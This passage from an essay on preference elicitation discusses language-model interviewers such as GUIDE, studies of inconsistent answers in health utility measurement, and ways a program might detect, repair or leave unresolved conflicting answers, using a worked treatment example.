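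These results provide little evidence about the axioms for lotteries. The hospital and transplant programs both represented a policy as a list of weighted features, so the trials tested whether an additive score fits people's choices. A user could violate substitutability in every standard gamble and still get good advice from either program.

### Language models as interviewers

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to interpret remarks such as "I'd never invest in tobacco", which a fixed questionnaire can't use. It keeps the person's preferences in a separate mathematical model, which by default applies Bayesian elicitation to 200 possible sets of weights. Before each turn, the program works out which of several kinds of question should do most to settle the ranking of the options, and the language model then words the chosen question.

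GUIDE also looks for contradictions. If an investment scores highly under the current weights but breaks a rule the user has stated, the program can ask about the rule. This check doesn't test the axioms, so someone who reversed a preference between two lotteries, as in Allais's problem, might never trigger it.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the program on simulated investors. It gave better early recommendations than previous programs or language models alone, but mixing different kinds of question made later recommendations less stable. Because the investors were simulated, the tests can't show how real people react when a program points out a contradiction.

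Zilberstein and colleagues' trial offers some evidence on whether a language model could replace the mathematical model. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave three language models these explanations and the participants' earlier answers, and had them predict the answers to the check questions. The best language model predicted 79.2% correctly, compared with 82.3% for the additive function. The difference of four questions out of 130 is too small to establish that the function is better, but the explanations gave the language models no visible advantage.

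Some programs go further and have a language model answer for the person, for instance by estimating how much they would pay for a flight. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels. The models' judgments contained large, persistent inconsistencies, so no single utility function could reproduce them. These inconsistencies come from the language model and may not reflect the person's own preferences at all.

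*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether language models could use information from interviews to predict people's answers to five pairs of questions, each posing the same trade-off in two forms. The predictions were more consistent than the people's own answers, and the models did no better than chance at matching whether a given person was consistent. A program therefore can't replace check questions with a language model's guess about whether its user obeys the axioms.

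### How often answers conflict

Health researchers have the most data on conflicting answers, because they often ask about conditions with an obvious order. Suppose the patient in the treatment example says that she prefers mild to severe disability, but her indifference probabilities are 85% for mild and 95% for severe disability, with death otherwise. By monotonicity, the 95% gamble is better than the 85% gamble, so by transitivity she should prefer severe disability, which contradicts her stated preference.

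Lenert, Sturley and Rupnow (2003), in *Toward Improved Methods for Measurement of Utility*, found misorderings of this kind in 17% of ratings from computer interviews with 563 internet users. Other studies counted people instead of ratings. *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity* found that 31% of 407 Koreans gave inconsistent answers to standard gambles and 21% did so on a rating scale. *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states* found inconsistent answers from 44% of 1,296 people, but classed most of these people as only slightly inconsistent.

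The percentages depend partly on how many conditions each person values, since more conditions give more chances to put two in the wrong order. People made these ordering errors even though human interviewers conducted the time trade-off interviews and spent about six minutes on a practice example before the 14-minute main task.

A shorter questionnaire may work about as well as a computer interview. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* asked melanoma patients in Germany one question about each condition, without varying the probability step by step. Of these patients, 11.3% misordered the conditions, compared with 11.2% in an earlier American study that used computer interviews. The paper cautions that the other patients didn't necessarily understand the task.

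Many patients in both studies said the questions upset them. The researchers suspect that this is a general problem with asking ill people to imagine risking instant death. This distress is a reason to avoid unnecessary standard gambles, including the extra ones a program might present after finding a conflict.

### The dispute over repair

Lenert and colleagues' program let people correct their misorderings. Those with one or two errors had a 75% chance of repairing them, and their final utilities were similar to those of people who had made no apparent error. The researchers concluded that the repairs were successful.

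We would expect this similarity if the errors were slips. It is weaker evidence that each person ended up with their own considered preference, because the program accepted only answers in the expected order, and someone could get an answer accepted by moving a number just far enough. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues studied how people use elicitation interfaces and confirmed that users don't want to spend extra effort where it seems unnecessary. A user who sees an error message may therefore make whatever change gets rid of it.

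Suppose that the patient agrees that mild disability should score at least as high as severe disability. Several repairs would achieve this. Treatment A scores 0.50 + 0.40m + 0.10s, where m and s are the utilities of mild and severe disability, and treatment B scores 0.94:

| Repair | Mild disability | Severe disability | Score of A | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise mild disability | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.975 | A |
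| Lower severe disability | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.925 | B |
| Move each halfway | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.950 | A |

A program that suggested one of these repairs would in effect be choosing her treatment. Looking for the smallest change doesn't help, because each repair changes her answers by the same total, 0.10. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explores smallest-change repairs in general. If a ranking of sure options is circular, the method is to find the nearest ranking that isn't. The author also tried two ways of representing inconsistent preferences over lotteries and found neither satisfactory.

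It is safer to show the patient both answers and ask which one looks wrong, without proposing a number. She might realise she misread the question about severe disability. The adviser should then ask that question again and leave the other answer alone. This takes longer than an automatic repair, but the patient gives the new number herself.

In Lenert and colleagues' sample, people who refused to repair their errors scored the best condition lower and the worst one higher than other people did. The researchers warn that including them may bias the average. Their narrower range of scores could come from inattention or from difficulty telling the conditions apart. The Korean researchers also found that utilities generally differed between consistent and inconsistent participants, so excluding the inconsistent ones from a survey would change its results, and an adviser would still have to help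 them.

The case for repair is strongest for misorderings, because hardly anyone, on reflection, would choose a severe disability over a mild one. It is weaker for violations of independence, because many people in the revision experiments kept their answers after seeing that they had violated it. A program that kept asking until the conflict disappeared would get a utility function from those people too, but they might have changed their answers mainly to end the questioning.

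### Other ways to handle a conflict

Repeating a question is the simplest alternative, and it can expose a slip without suggesting an answer. It works best when the person has a stable preference. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* found that the utility functions fitted to people's answers were precise and changed little over two weeks. But when people ranked the outcomes before assigning utilities, the errors in successive answers were highly correlated. A preliminary ranking might therefore reduce misorderings but still leave a whole series of answers too high or too low.

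A person may also give two different answers to the same question and be sincere both times. Chen and Liu point out that inconsistent choices can come from *state-dependent utility*, where a person's preferences vary with their circumstances. A patient in severe pain might accept a risk of death that she would refuse on a better day. An average of her two answers would not match her preferences on either day, so the adviser should first find out what has changed.

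If a question keeps producing conflicting answers, the program can switch to another kind. The Korean participants were consistent more often on the rating scale than on the standard gamble. However, a rating doesn't measure what someone would risk for an outcome, so the switch may remove the conflict by measuring something else. Comparing two lotteries is closer to the original question, though people may find it harder. Some evidence suggests that users welcome variety. In a preliminary user study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), people mostly chose questions about features early in a conversation with a recommendation program, but no single style suited every stage. The study doesn't establish which questions people answer most accurately.

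Allowing for errors has no downside for the user at first. Johnston and colleagues' program allowed for errors in the answers up to a total limit, which grew from about 0.18 after one answer to 0.57 after ten. They set a higher limit than in the earlier simulations because they couldn't know how noisy real people's answers would be, and they accepted that the advice might become too cautious. The recommendations based on random questions used the same limit, so the trial supports the method's choice of questions but can't show whether allowing for errors helped.

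A wider margin also doesn't fix a wrong model. Adam and Destercke (2022), in *Repair preference elicitation*, note that the strong guarantees of standard robust methods depend on both error-free answers and the right family of functions. If a user's preferences aren't additive, a program that assumes they are may need such a large margin to fit the answers that it has little information left to base its advice on.

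Some refusals should be recorded as rules instead of numbers. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* gives the example of a patient with a principle against suicide, who may be unable to consider a gamble with a 50% chance of immediate death. The article suggests that a procedure modelled on the psychiatric interview could bring out such principles. GUIDE can store a principle as a hard rule, which removes every option that breaks it, or as a soft rule, which only lowers the scores of those options.

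A hard rule against any risk of death would remove treatment B and leave treatment A. But if every treatment carried some risk, the rule would remove them all, even though a patient who put survival first would still want the safest one. The rule would also be a mistake for a patient who objected to the gamble in the interview but would accept a small surgical risk in real life. Later answers about weights could not restore the treatments it removed, so the program should ask about actual treatments before it records the rule.

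The program can also leave a conflict between answers unresolved and check whether it affects the recommendation. Suppose one answer puts the patient's utility for mild disability at 0.95 and another puts it at 0.90, with severe disability settled at 0.70. Treatment A then scores either 0.95 or 0.93. If treatment B offered a 92% chance of full recovery, A would be better under both answers, and she wouldn't need to answer any more questions. If B offered a 94% chance, the program should tell her that the recommendation depends on which answer she stands by.

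Pommeranz and colleagues reported that people found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences affect how desirable outcomes are, which suggests that some would welcome such an explanation. GUIDE already reports the second-best option and a measure of confidence based on its distance from the best. However, that distance could be large under one of two disputed answers and negative under the other. Reporting both scores still leaves the patient with a hard decision, but narrows it to whether she would rather live with mild disability or take a 92.5% chance of full recovery and a 7.5% chance of death.
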